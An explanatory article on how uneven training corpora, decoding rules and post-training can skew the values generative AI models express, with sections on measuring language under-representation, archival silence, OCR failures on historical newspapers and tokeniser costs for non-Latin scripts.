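# Unrepresentative training data and value lock-in in generative AI

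## How a written record becomes a model's habits

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn to produce text, images or speech from a training corpus, a very large collection of existing examples. Many researchers argue that these corpora cover some societies in detail and others barely, or only from outsiders' perspectives, and that the values models express are skewed in the same way. Some claim that this skew could become permanent. That outcome is called value lock-in, a state in which one set of values persistently dominates and alternatives have become marginal or vanished. The related term "value-lock" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021).

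### Predicting the next token

Language models are the easiest case to explain. Software first cuts text into tokens, the units a model processes, each usually a word or part of a word. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? After "happy birthday to", most of the probability should sit on "you". After "the bride wore a", it spreads over many words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage:

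$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Such a model outputs a list of probabilities for the next word. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against saying that the model "predicts the next word". Picking one word from the list is a separate decision, and somebody has to choose a rule for it. Two products that use the same model can therefore produce quite different text.

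Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, and infinite at $p = 0$. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text.

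Nothing in this penalty refers to the world, as Aboulalaâ points out. It refers to text. A model that predicts well what people wrote gets a low penalty, whether or not they wrote the truth, and whether or not they live like most other people. (Many image generators work differently, turning random noise into a picture by small steps, but they too fit a probability distribution to a corpus.)

### Pretraining and post-training

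Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the contents of a very large corpus. Before it starts, developers collect the material, delete duplicates and filter out what they do not want. The resulting base model will continue almost any text in the manner of its corpus, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with another question.

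Post-training covers the later stages, which use smaller, chosen datasets to shape how the model answers, reasons and behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a specific dataset, such as demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

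The K2 Team (2026), at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports in *K2-Horizon* that it pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated material, in an intermediate stage that developers call midtraining. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the term has no standard definition, but the stage typically uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. The team next used reinforcement learning in five domains, such as search and scientific reasoning, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the pretraining figure. The pretraining data also included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that software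 generated, so people did not write all of the record the model learned from.

Two groups of people therefore shape a model's habits. The first is the huge number of people whose writing ended up in the corpus, most of whom wrote without AI in mind. The second is the far smaller group that writes the demonstrations, rates the answers or designs the scoring.

### A hundred weddings

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages about weddings, and each of them reaches the words "the bride wore a" and goes on to name a colour. In 95 the dress is white and in 5 it is red. Ignore every other word, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "white". The average penalty is

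$$L(p)=-0.95\log p-0.05\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest where $0.95/p = 0.05/(1-p)$, which is at $p = 0.95$. The penalty there is 0.199. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.693, at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.240, and at $p = 1$ it is infinite, because the model would have ruled out five dresses that exist. So pretraining does not round a majority up. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the general form: for any context in the corpus, the ideal prediction is the share of times that each token follows it there.

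If the software writes about 100 new weddings by sampling, which means drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities, about 95 of the dresses will be white and 5 red. This is called reproduction, because the output has the same imbalance as the corpus. If the software always picks the most likely word, a rule called greedy decoding, all 100 dresses will be white. This amplification requires no further prejudice in the data and no error in the model.

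Most practical settings lie somewhere between these two. A setting called temperature, $T$, raises the odds to the power $1/T$. If the odds of white against red start at 19 to 1, then at $T = 0.5$ they become 19 squared, or 361 to 1. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, and the software samples from that set. Aboulalaâ gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range. At a threshold of 0.9, "white" is the only word kept, so the software always picks it.

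| How the software picks the colour | Red dresses in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 187 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 50 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 15 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 3 |
| Sampling, temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 |
| Always the likeliest word | 0 |

The list is trimmed because a real vocabulary has a long tail of words that make no sense in context. Aboulalaâ calculates that if this tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a passage of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one absurd word, and everything after that word has to build on it. Trimming removes such words, but it also removes the red dress, because a rule based only on probabilities cannot distinguish a rare custom from a mistake.

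*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates a second reason with a similar case. A hypothetical dataset contains photographs of women in healthcare, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the photographs to show which is which. The most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. A classifier that samples its labels keeps the two-to-one ratio but makes more mistakes. Likewise, in the wedding example, always guessing white is right for 95 dresses in 100, while guessing in proportion is right for only 90.5. Grading a system one answer at a time therefore favors the one that leaves out the minority.

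The 95-to-5 split in the example applies to a prompt that leaves the setting open. If the five red passages all name a particular region, a well-fitted model will put most of its probability on red when the prompt names that region. The majority determines the default answer, which people get when they do not know what else to ask for. The split also doesn't measure how common red is at actual weddings. The training penalty is the same whether red is the colour at one wedding in twenty or one in three.

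### How far real models fit the example

The example assumes a "well-fitted" model. Izzo tested this assumption on Pythia, a family of openly documented base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, by comparing the models' predictions with the actual counts in their training corpus. In a sample balanced by length and frequency, the two distributions matched almost perfectly for a fifth of the contexts and barely overlapped for others. Much of that mismatch is unimportant, because a context that occurs once or twice has no stable frequencies to match. But some contexts occurred more than ten thousand times and still fitted badly, and these tended to have many plausible continuations. Where the models missed, they were usually underconfident. A lopsided choice between two words is among the easier cases to fit, so 95 to 5 looks like a fair idealisation for a base model, though Pythia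 is small by current standards.

Post-trained models fit it much less well. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to give one answer with probability 70% and another with probability 30%. It gave the first answer every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to the other answer and stuck to it. The collapse is present in the model's probabilities before any word is drawn. On some tasks the odds of the favourite were above a million to one, and recovering a 70-to-30 split would take a sampling temperature near 17, when the maximum setting is 2. In OLMo-2, a model with a fully public training history, the average distance from the requested distribution (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible) grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive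 post-training stages.

Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect something like this. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's answers split 95 to 5, but the average score is highest when the model always gives the top-rated answer, however small its lead. If raters give white-dress answers 0.81 and red-dress answers 0.80, the average is highest when every dress is white. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model, which softens the effect. Reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Jang and colleagues also found the collapse in a Mistral model whose makers describe supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

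These experiments differ somewhat from the wedding case. The percentages came from the prompt rather than a corpus, and the base models were unreliable samplers too. But GPT-4o correctly described the 70-to-30 distribution when asked to do so in a single reply. A model can apparently retain the information that some brides wear red and still never write about a bride in red, and a person who asks once and sees one white dress can't tell that anything is missing.

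The picking rule can also be hidden from users, deep in the software. Diffusion language models start with a page of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, by default draws a candidate word for each blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probability. A drawn "red" is therefore more likely to be turned back into a blank than a drawn "white". *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this multiplies the majority's odds by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. Applied to the weddings, the same factor would leave about 2 red dresses in 100. The paper recommends reporting the model's own odds separately from whatever the sampler adds, which seems right, because a sampler can be changed in an afternoon but changing the model's odds requires more training.

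### The argument in five premises

A lopsided corpus is only the beginning of the case for value lock-in. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The digital record covers societies unevenly.
2. Collection, filtering and training narrow it further.
3. Models reproduce both the gaps and the judgements in the data.
4. Their output shapes people and later data.
5. The result therefore becomes hard to reverse.

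Each premise can hold or fail separately. Developers might compensate for an uneven record when they choose their data, so that training does not narrow it. A corpus could sample every society in exact proportion and still carry the judgements of unjust ones, so part of the third premise does not depend on the first. People might read a thousand machine-written accounts of weddings and still marry in red. The "therefore" in the last premise needs separate support, because the influence of models could be large and still be easy to undo, if a developer can retrain them or users can switch to a rival with different habits.

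A model's bias becomes lock-in only when it can no longer be corrected, or when correcting it has become so expensive that nobody does. If the model that describes every bride as wearing white still gives red a probability of 5%, changing a setting may correct the bias. If post-training has reduced that 5% to zero, the developers can go back to the base model and the corpus. If the corpus never included red dresses, somebody can collect descriptions of them, provided that people still hold such weddings and still want to describe them.

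## What under-representation means and how it is measured

The first premise of the argument is that the digital record covers societies unevenly. That is easy to accept and hard to pin down, because "unevenly" implies a comparison with something. A society is under-represented when its share of a corpus is smaller than a stated yardstick, such as its share of the world's people, would give it:

$$R=\frac{\text{share of the corpus}}{\text{share set by the yardstick}}$$

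If $R$ is 1, the two shares match. If it is below 1, the society is under-represented.

English, for example, was the language of 42.6% of the pages in Common Crawl in February 2026, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Roughly 5% of the world's people speak English as a first language, and roughly 18% speak it at all. So $R$ for English is over 8 if only native speakers count, and a little over 2 if all speakers count.

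### Four yardsticks

The share of speakers is the easiest yardstick to apply, because software can guess the language of a page. But people who speak several languages are counted more than once. In its *WWW State of Multilingualism*, OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages on the internet, estimates that first- and second-language speakers together number 1.44 times as many as first-language speakers alone. The shares of all languages therefore add up to 144% of humanity unless somebody rescales them.

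A population yardstick compares the share of text written by a society's members, in any language, with their share of the world's population. This is closer to what most people mean by representation, but web pages rarely show where their authors live. In one 2025 crawl, Common Crawl found 55% of addresses on generic domains such as .com, which aren't tied to a place, and 42% on country domains. Even country domains can mislead, since few of the sites on .tv, Tuvalu's domain, have anything to do with Tuvalu.

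Another measure counts the places that texts describe, regardless of who wrote them. A country scores well if many people write about it, even if they are outsiders writing about a war or a famous beach. The last measure is the share of texts about a society that its own members wrote. This share has no obvious correct value, since outsiders write about every society, but a difference between 20% in one country and 90% in another is still meaningful.

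In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 1,000 documents and a country has 2% of the world's people. Half of the country's people speak a national language that nobody else speaks, and the other half speak English. The corpus has 2 documents in the national language and 8 that the country's people wrote in English. It also has 24 documents about places in the country, 6 of them written by locals.

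| Yardstick | In the corpus | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the national language | 2 documents (0.2%) | 1% of the world's people | R = 0.2 |
| Population | 10 documents by its people (1%) | 2% of the world's people | R = 0.5 |
| Places described | 24 documents (2.4%) | 2% of the world's people | R = 1.2 |
| Authorship | 6 of the 24 documents about it | No agreed share | 25% local |

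A campaigner could truthfully quote the 0.2 and a developer the 1.2. Authorship matters most for an argument about values, because 18 of those 24 documents record what visitors thought of the place. But authorship is also the hardest measure to apply to billions of pages, and nearly all the published figures are about languages instead.

### How much of the web is in English?

After English, the biggest languages in the February 2026 crawl were Russian (6.2%), German (5.8%), Japanese (5.7%), Chinese (5.0%), and Spanish and French (4.5% each). The other identified languages made up 22.7%, and 3.1% was unidentified. German had more pages than Chinese, although German has about 130 million speakers and Chinese has more than a billion. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted speakers against web addresses and found the same mismatch for languages of poorer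 countries, some of which have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Other counts give quite different results. OBDILCI estimated in April 2026 that English makes up 20% of all web pages and Chinese 19%. On the million most visited sites, it found 22% for English and 3% for Chinese. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts sites rather than pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026. Hindi makes up 3.8% of pages in OBDILCI's whole-web estimate, 0.75% on the most visited sites, and under 0.1% of sites in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The highest of these Hindi figures is more than 37 times the lowest.

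Part of the disagreement is about multilingual sites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) argues that earlier methods were strongly biased towards English because they took too little account of these sites. It estimates that 15% of all sites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. Correcting for this seems fair when measuring what people can read, but it is less helpful for determining who wrote it, because the Hindi version of a foreign hotel chain's site is in Hindi but does not come from India.

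Some of the numbers are also unstable. W3Techs' figure for German fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and was back at 6.0% by February 2026. A change in the sample or the software seems more likely than a real change of that size in German websites.

The Common Crawl figure is more relevant to training, because a model can learn only from pages that somebody collected. Skrenta (2026), writing for the Common Crawl Foundation in *Q2 2026 Update*, gave a different standard for the archive, saying that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". A crawl could fully meet that standard and still contain very little from people who publish very little online.

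The software behind Common Crawl's language figures recognises only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so most small languages would have a share of zero however much their speakers published. It also counts only the main language of each page. Common Crawl helped to build a test of how well such software works on web pages, which it announced in *CommonLID* (2026), but the test covers only 109 languages.

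### Vitality and digitality

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares languages' use offline with their presence online. It scores all 7,613 languages in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, on both.

"Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating from 0 (international) to 10 (extinct). The rating reflects whether parents pass the language on to their children and whether institutions support it. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in:

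- 159 billion web pages from Common Crawl
- 64 million Wikipedia articles
- 114,000 datasets and 447,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share both
- 474,000 entries in the catalogue of the Open Language Archives Community

Khanna and Li boiled each set of measures down to one score with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising measures that tend to rise and fall together. They then subtracted:

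$$\text{Representation}=\text{Digitality}_{\text{normalised}}-\text{Vitality}_{\text{normalised}}$$

A negative result means that the language is weaker online than its life offline would suggest. Khanna and Li also sorted the languages into four groups, which they describe as cut at the median of each scale:

| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | Above median | Above median | 33% |
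| Digital Echoes | Below median | Above median | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Below median | Below median | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | Above median | Below median | 27% |

Their opening example is Javanese, which has over 69 million speakers and hardly any presence on the platforms that supply training data. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. The February 2026 crawl held 2.1 billion pages, as Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) records. In proportion to world population, about 17 million of them would be in Javanese and about 80,000 in Icelandic. (80,000 pages is probably too few to teach a model good Icelandic, so a share can be proportionate and still be inadequate.)

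Javanese is less well represented online than Icelandic, but the same isn't necessarily true of the people who speak it. Most Javanese speakers also use Indonesian, which OBDILCI estimates accounts for 2% of all web pages, so some of what Javanese people think and do is recorded in Indonesian. Icelanders also write in English, but they can find a great deal in Icelandic.

The four groups are less reliable. Their shares add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can plausibly explain. Strongholds and Invisible Giants are both supposed to be above the median for vitality, but together they make up 60% of languages, and no more than half of any list can be above its median. The paper's charts divide the languages at zero, which is normally the mean on a standardised scale, so the groups may have been split at the mean instead.

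The name "Invisible Giants" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because a language can belong to the group without being large. The abstract describes approximately 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers", but only about 400 languages have even one million native speakers, and many of those are Strongholds. Languages in the group have to be above the median, but most languages on the list are small, so one with 20,000 speakers who all teach it to their children could well qualify. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 2,000 languages as "collectively spoken by millions", which would be true even if each had only a thousand speakers. Javanese is large, with 69 million speakers, but the size of every other language in the group has to be checked separately.

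Digitality has its own weaknesses. Khanna and Li identified the languages of web pages with two programs, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions recognise fewer than 200 languages each. For other languages, a low web score may mean that nobody writes the language online or that the software cannot recognise it. Digitality also draws on an archive catalogue, so a linguist who deposits field recordings raises a language's score even if its speakers never go online. Khanna and Li acknowledge that clergy, scholars or learners may similarly produce much of the text for Digital Echoes. They also note that private messages are missing from their data, though this matters less for training because such messages mostly don't end up in corpora.

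The geographic pattern still holds. The languages with the largest gaps cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas, while even small European languages tend to do well. Khanna and Li attribute this to colonial rule, but a map alone cannot separate that cause from poverty, schooling or a preference for speech over writing.

### Counting models and testing them

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a simpler measure, the number of models on Hugging Face that supported each of 6,003 languages. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, and a language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models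 as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten.

Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English all had more models than their numbers of speakers would suggest. For a language with no native speakers, $R$ is infinite, which suggests that developers consider more than the number of speakers. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language from a television series, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had none.

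These figures measure developers' effort, not how much text exists or how well the models perform. The World Bank reports that language models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French, on tasks such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It also reports that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. The 45-point gap may be much smaller by now, because it comes from a benchmark that predates the current generation of models, and the World Bank notes that newer models are increasingly capable in the 13 official languages of Mali.

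A model's accuracy in a language is a poor measure of how much text in that language it was trained on. Models carry over much of what they learn in one language to another, so a model might answer questions in flawless Hausa but describe weddings using what it learned from English pages.

### Hard cases

Measuring representation by number of speakers is most obviously misleading for languages that many countries share. Newspapers in Lagos and London both count toward the 42.6% for English, and that figure doesn't show how much text came from each. Nigeria could therefore be nearly absent from a corpus in which its official language dominates. Arabic has over 400 million speakers, but models learn mostly from the formal written standard. The World Bank cites an experiment in which researchers replaced one key word in formal Arabic sentences with its everyday Egyptian equivalent, and a leading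 model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%.

Even plentiful text in a language might not reflect the society that speaks it. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) warn against treating language and culture as interchangeable. They cite tests in which models working in Arabic, including some built for Arabic, kept favouring Western names and settings.

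A minority inside a well-recorded country is overlooked for the opposite reason. The United States does very well on any national count, yet Occhini and colleagues found clusters of languages in California, and in Queensland, Australia, that have no models at all. Measuring each minority separately would require somebody to decide where to stop dividing, since every minority has its own regions, classes and generations, and the numbers soon become too small to mean much. Small languages in rich countries aren't always neglected. Finland's Saami languages have far more models than their numbers of speakers would predict, which Occhini and colleagues credit to European support for minority languages.

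If outsiders such as anthropologists, missionaries and travel writers produced most of the texts about a people, that people may score well on places described but badly on authorship. Counting texts in the people's own language does not solve this. Khanna and Li cite research showing that commercial language technology still relies on translations and grammars from colonial-era missionaries. For some languages, a Bible translation is among the longest texts available. A page count would include it as the community's own writing, even though foreigners chose the book and often did much of the translating.

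The hardest case is a community that prefers not to be recorded. It may keep certain ceremonies or stories private, or want no part in a public dataset at all. It then scores near zero on every measure except perhaps places described, just as a neglected community would, and a developer who tried to raise its $R$ would override its wishes. Common Crawl accepts that languages and the texts in them belong to their communities. It asks speakers to suggest websites, and its crawler skips pages whose owners have asked it to. This respects the choices of website owners, but many people in communities that prefer not to be recorded don't own websites.

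One could exclude such communities from the calculation, so that their absence from the data no longer counted as under-representation. But someone would first have to ask them, and members of the same community may disagree.

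## Why the historical record is uneven

A low $R$ shows that a society is missing from a corpus, but not why. Its people may have written little, or they may have written a great deal that later burned or that nobody has scanned. Historians and archivists call all these cases archival silence, the absence of people or events from the record because of how people made, kept, catalogued or digitised it. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *archival silence* includes distortion as well as absence, whether intentional or not, and also covers communities that choose to withhold their records.

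The idea owes most to the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, although he did not use the exact phrase. Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, argued that silences enter history at four moments:

- the making of sources, when somebody notes an event or doesn't
- the making of archives, when somebody gathers sources and keeps them
- the making of narratives, when somebody retrieves sources to tell a story
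- the making of "history in the final instance", when people settle which stories matter

The four moments overlap in practice, and Trouillot offered them as tools for analysis. They are mainly useful for showing that different silences need different remedies. The sources already contained thin but sufficient evidence about one forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, so Trouillot only had to rearrange it. The revolution as a whole was harder because, he argued, it was unthinkable to people at the time, so the sources present it as insignificant. Scanning more of the same archives might help a language model learn about the colonel, but it would help much less with the revolution, because it would mostly add pages by people who could not take it seriously.

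(Even the word is in dispute. *Archival Silences*, a collection of essays on archives around the world, questions whether "silence" is too benign a name for destruction and concealment.)

### Who writes things down

Societies that pass on their history by word of mouth are the first to be left out of the historical record. Trouillot recalls that some European colonisers found no grammar books among the peoples they ruled and concluded that the local languages had no grammar. They were comparing European scholarship about language with other people's everyday speech. A lack of documents is similarly poor evidence that a society kept no history. *"The Archive" Is Not an Archives* (Caswell, 2016) quotes the Indigenous Australian scholar Shannon Faulkhead, who holds that a record can be a person's memory, a community or the land itself. By that definition, oral societies have many records, but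 web crawlers cannot collect them.

Colonised peoples often appear in the historical record through the writing of administrators. *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the voice of the ruling elite dominates colonial archives. Trouillot's example of a strike shows that accurate records can leave out people's reasons for acting. Workers who stay at home may be on strike, or they may have agreed not to come in if more than ten inches of snow fell. Only their reasons distinguish the two, so an employer's accurate list of absentees does not show whether they were on strike. A colonial tax roll can have the same defect even if every entry is correct.

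### What survives, and what people can find

Most old documents have been lost. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much medieval European literature is missing, using a model that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The model estimated that the study's 3,648 documents were 9% of an original total of more than 40,000, according to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* A work survives if at least one copy does, and the survival rate of works varies by language. The University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?* reports that 80% of the works in German, Icelandic and Irish survive, but less than 50% of those in Dutch, English and French.

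A work is much more likely to survive if it has many copies. If each copy independently had a 9% chance of surviving, a work with two copies would have a 17% chance and a work with ten copies a 61% chance. A society with many scribes or printers therefore keeps more of its works, even if fire and damp destroy the same share of its paper as elsewhere.

Medieval works in English survived poorly in the comparison, yet English still accounts for over 40% of Common Crawl's pages. Medieval survival evidently has little to do with a language's share of the web, most of which dates from the last thirty years. The losses have more effect on what a model can learn about the past and on what living writers can look up and repeat.

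Some losses are deliberate. Caswell describes how Serb nationalist forces shelled the National and University Library in Sarajevo in August 1992 and burned more than two million books, manuscripts, newspapers and other items in three days. Archivists also discard material as part of their ordinary work. Caswell argues that their judgements of what is worth keeping, known as appraisal, depend on their training, employer and politics.

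A document can survive and still be hard to find. Western archives traditionally follow the principle of provenance, which means keeping each creator's records together in the creator's own order. This preserves evidence about the office that produced a file. But if the file is about a villager's land dispute, the villager will probably appear in the catalogue under the district officer's name, if at all, whether or not the label itself is prejudiced. Caswell describes one answer, Chris Hurley's idea of "parallel provenance", which traces colonial records to both the colonisers who wrote them and the people they wrote about.

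Scanning is expensive, so institutions have to choose what to put online. Błoch, Martos Oms and Santana, who studied records from African territories under Portuguese rule between 1640 and 1822, found that digitisation efforts systematically under-represent African archives. Black American newspaper editors published a great deal, and much of it survives, but many of these papers are not yet online. Howard University holds over 2,000 titles on 2,847 reels of microfilm. Much of the collection had still not been digitised in late 2025, and the university aims to put 60% of it online.

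### When software reads the page

Most text models can't learn from a scanned newspaper until optical character recognition (OCR) software has turned the page images into text. In *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, Beyene and Dancy (2026) reviewed OCR research from 2006 to 2025, starting from 80 papers. They found that Black newspapers rarely appear in the data that developers report using to train or test OCR.

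Of the 13 systems compared, at least five were trained on the same collection of about 42 million pages from American tobacco lawsuits. Others were trained on scientific papers, modern web documents or artificial images. None of the developers reported using Black newspapers, but several disclose very little about their data, so the newspapers may still have been used. Of seven benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, only one focuses on historical documents, and those are in Arabic.

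Beyene and Dancy also object to the usual score, the character error rate, which counts the character corrections needed to turn the software's text into the true text. They argue that a system could read every letter correctly, scramble the order of the columns and still get a perfect score. This is true only if the test scores each line or block separately, because scrambled columns would greatly raise the error rate for a whole page. But even a whole-page score doesn't show whether the errors come from misread letters or misplaced columns, which need different fixes.

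They then ran three systems on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837:

| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Tesseract v5 | It took the lines between columns for text and read straight across the page, which mixed poetry with civic reports |
| Surya | It got stuck on the high-contrast type and repeated strings of characters |
| olmOCR 2 | It replaced some of the printed content with likelier text that it had made up |

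The olmOCR error is probably the worst for a training corpus because invented text can look normal, while strings of repeated characters are easy to detect and delete. In another study that Beyene and Dancy cite, 59% of GPT-4o's errors on Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries were anachronistic characters that made the text look older.

The test covered only one page, and the two researchers had no correct transcription to score it against. They also didn't run the systems on a white newspaper from the same year, so the experiment can't show that Black newspapers are transcribed less accurately than others of their age. Any old newspaper with narrow columns and poor microfilm might cause the same trouble. Even in German, the language of a rich country, modern systems without special training misread 50–70% of the characters in old Blackletter type. One project cut errors on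 such type by 84% after further training on suitable examples. The obstacle is therefore mostly who pays for the examples, which is also Beyene and Dancy's view, though newer models may need fewer of them.

### Losses multiply

Small disadvantages at successive steps can add up to a large one. In the following example, with invented numbers, two societies each write 1,000 documents. Each percentage applies to the documents that remain after the previous step.

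| Step | Society A | Left | Society B | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 30% | 300 | 60% | 600 |
| Enters a catalogue | 50% | 150 | 90% | 540 |
| Gets scanned | 10% | 15 | 50% | 270 |
| Becomes readable text | 60% | 9 | 98% | 265 |

$$0.30\times0.50\times0.10\times0.60=0.9\%\qquad 0.60\times0.90\times0.50\times0.98=26.5\%$$

Society B ends up with 29 times as much text as Society A, although no single step favours it by more than a factor of five. If Society A had also originally written only a tenth as much, Society B would end up with 294 times as much.

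Better OCR alone would raise Society A's total from 9 documents to 15. Scanning at Society B's rate would raise it to 45, and matching Society B at all three later steps would raise it to 132. The total cannot exceed 300, because the other 700 documents no longer exist. So of the 991 documents missing from the corpus, 291 could still be recovered with money and effort. Anyone who argues that the imbalance is permanent has to specify whether they mean the 700 lost documents or the 291 recoverable ones.

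### Scripts that computers handle badly

Text can survive all these steps and still be in a script that software handles badly. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) scored 300 writing systems on seven kinds of digital support, including OCR, keyboards, machine translation and the amount of text online. Only 29 (9.7%) had full support, but the 300 span 43,000 years and include extinct scripts, Morse code and Japanese family crests. It is more telling that 44 of the 158 systems Fukui counts as living have no place in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so people cannot exchange them as ordinary text.

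Fukui counted how many tokens four companies' tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, used per written character in the 45 scripts with enough text to measure. The text came mostly from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible. Tokenisers represent common sequences of characters as single tokens and break rare characters into several. The median script needed 8.6 times as many tokens per character as English, and the highest, Limbu, from the eastern Himalayas, needed 31.7 times as many. Adlam, which two Guinean teenagers invented in the 1980s for the Fulani language, needed 20.9 times as many. Companies often charge by the token, so Fukui describes the difference as a tax on users of these scripts.

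A query in Limbu costs more than an equivalent one in English, but probably not 31.7 times as much, as Fukui says. That figure would be right only if both queries needed the same number of characters. A written character in Limbu usually stands for a whole syllable. If English uses about two and a half letters per syllable, the same message costs closer to 13 times as much in Limbu.

Fukui's larger claim is that this cost descends from empire. The proposed path is that imperial intervention reduced the number of speakers, fewer speakers produced less web text, and less web text led to more tokens per character. Fukui estimated the strength of each link and multiplied them:

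$$(-0.68)\times(1.08)\times(-0.40)\approx0.29$$

Apart from its effects through speakers and web text, empire had an effect on token cost that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fukui takes this as a sign that the damage comes through communities and their writing, without any prejudice by engineers.

With only 45 scripts, the estimate is uncertain. The more conservative 95% confidence interval for the 0.29 runs from −0.04 to 0.67, so it includes zero. Leaving out Coptic alone lowers the estimate to 0.20. A statistical model of the whole path fitted badly in an earlier version with 38 scripts but almost perfectly with 45, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which scripts are included. Fukui calls the evidence "suggestive rather than confirmatory".

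Some of the links also need more proof than others. More speakers would be expected to produce more web text, and tokenisers would be expected to favour scripts with more text. The historical claim rests on the first link, from empire to speakers, which many other factors could also explain, such as geography, or literacy and state support before any conquest. Fukui checked that differences in national income don't explain the last link, but that check doesn't address the first. Adlam is also a poor example for the theory, because a script from the 1980s would have little text online whatever empires had done.

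### Four models, one set of mistakes?

In a separate experiment, Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of the 300 systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. Each model got between 74.5% and 81.5% of the 3,000 questions right. Fukui then took each model's error rate on each of the ten features and subtracted the rate expected from guessing. The results correlated between models at 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fukui concludes that the bias comes from the text that all four models learned from, since competing companies built them.

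The correlations are less impressive than they look. Each is based on only ten pairs of numbers. Subtracting the expected rate for each feature is a bigger problem, because that rate is the same for every model. If you subtract 5 from the first entry in two unrelated lists of numbers, 60 from the second and so on, the lists will start to rise and fall together. Fukui reports that the raw error rates agreed less well. When Fukui compared the models' accuracy on each of the 300 scripts, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

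All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions, and 137 of those answers were a mistaken "yes". Fukui attributes this to the models stereotyping unfamiliar scripts as sacred, ancient or pictorial because outsiders have described them that way. But 75 of the mistaken "yes" answers were about whether a script is "used for religion". Without those, there are 62 mistaken "yes" answers and 35 mistaken "no" answers.

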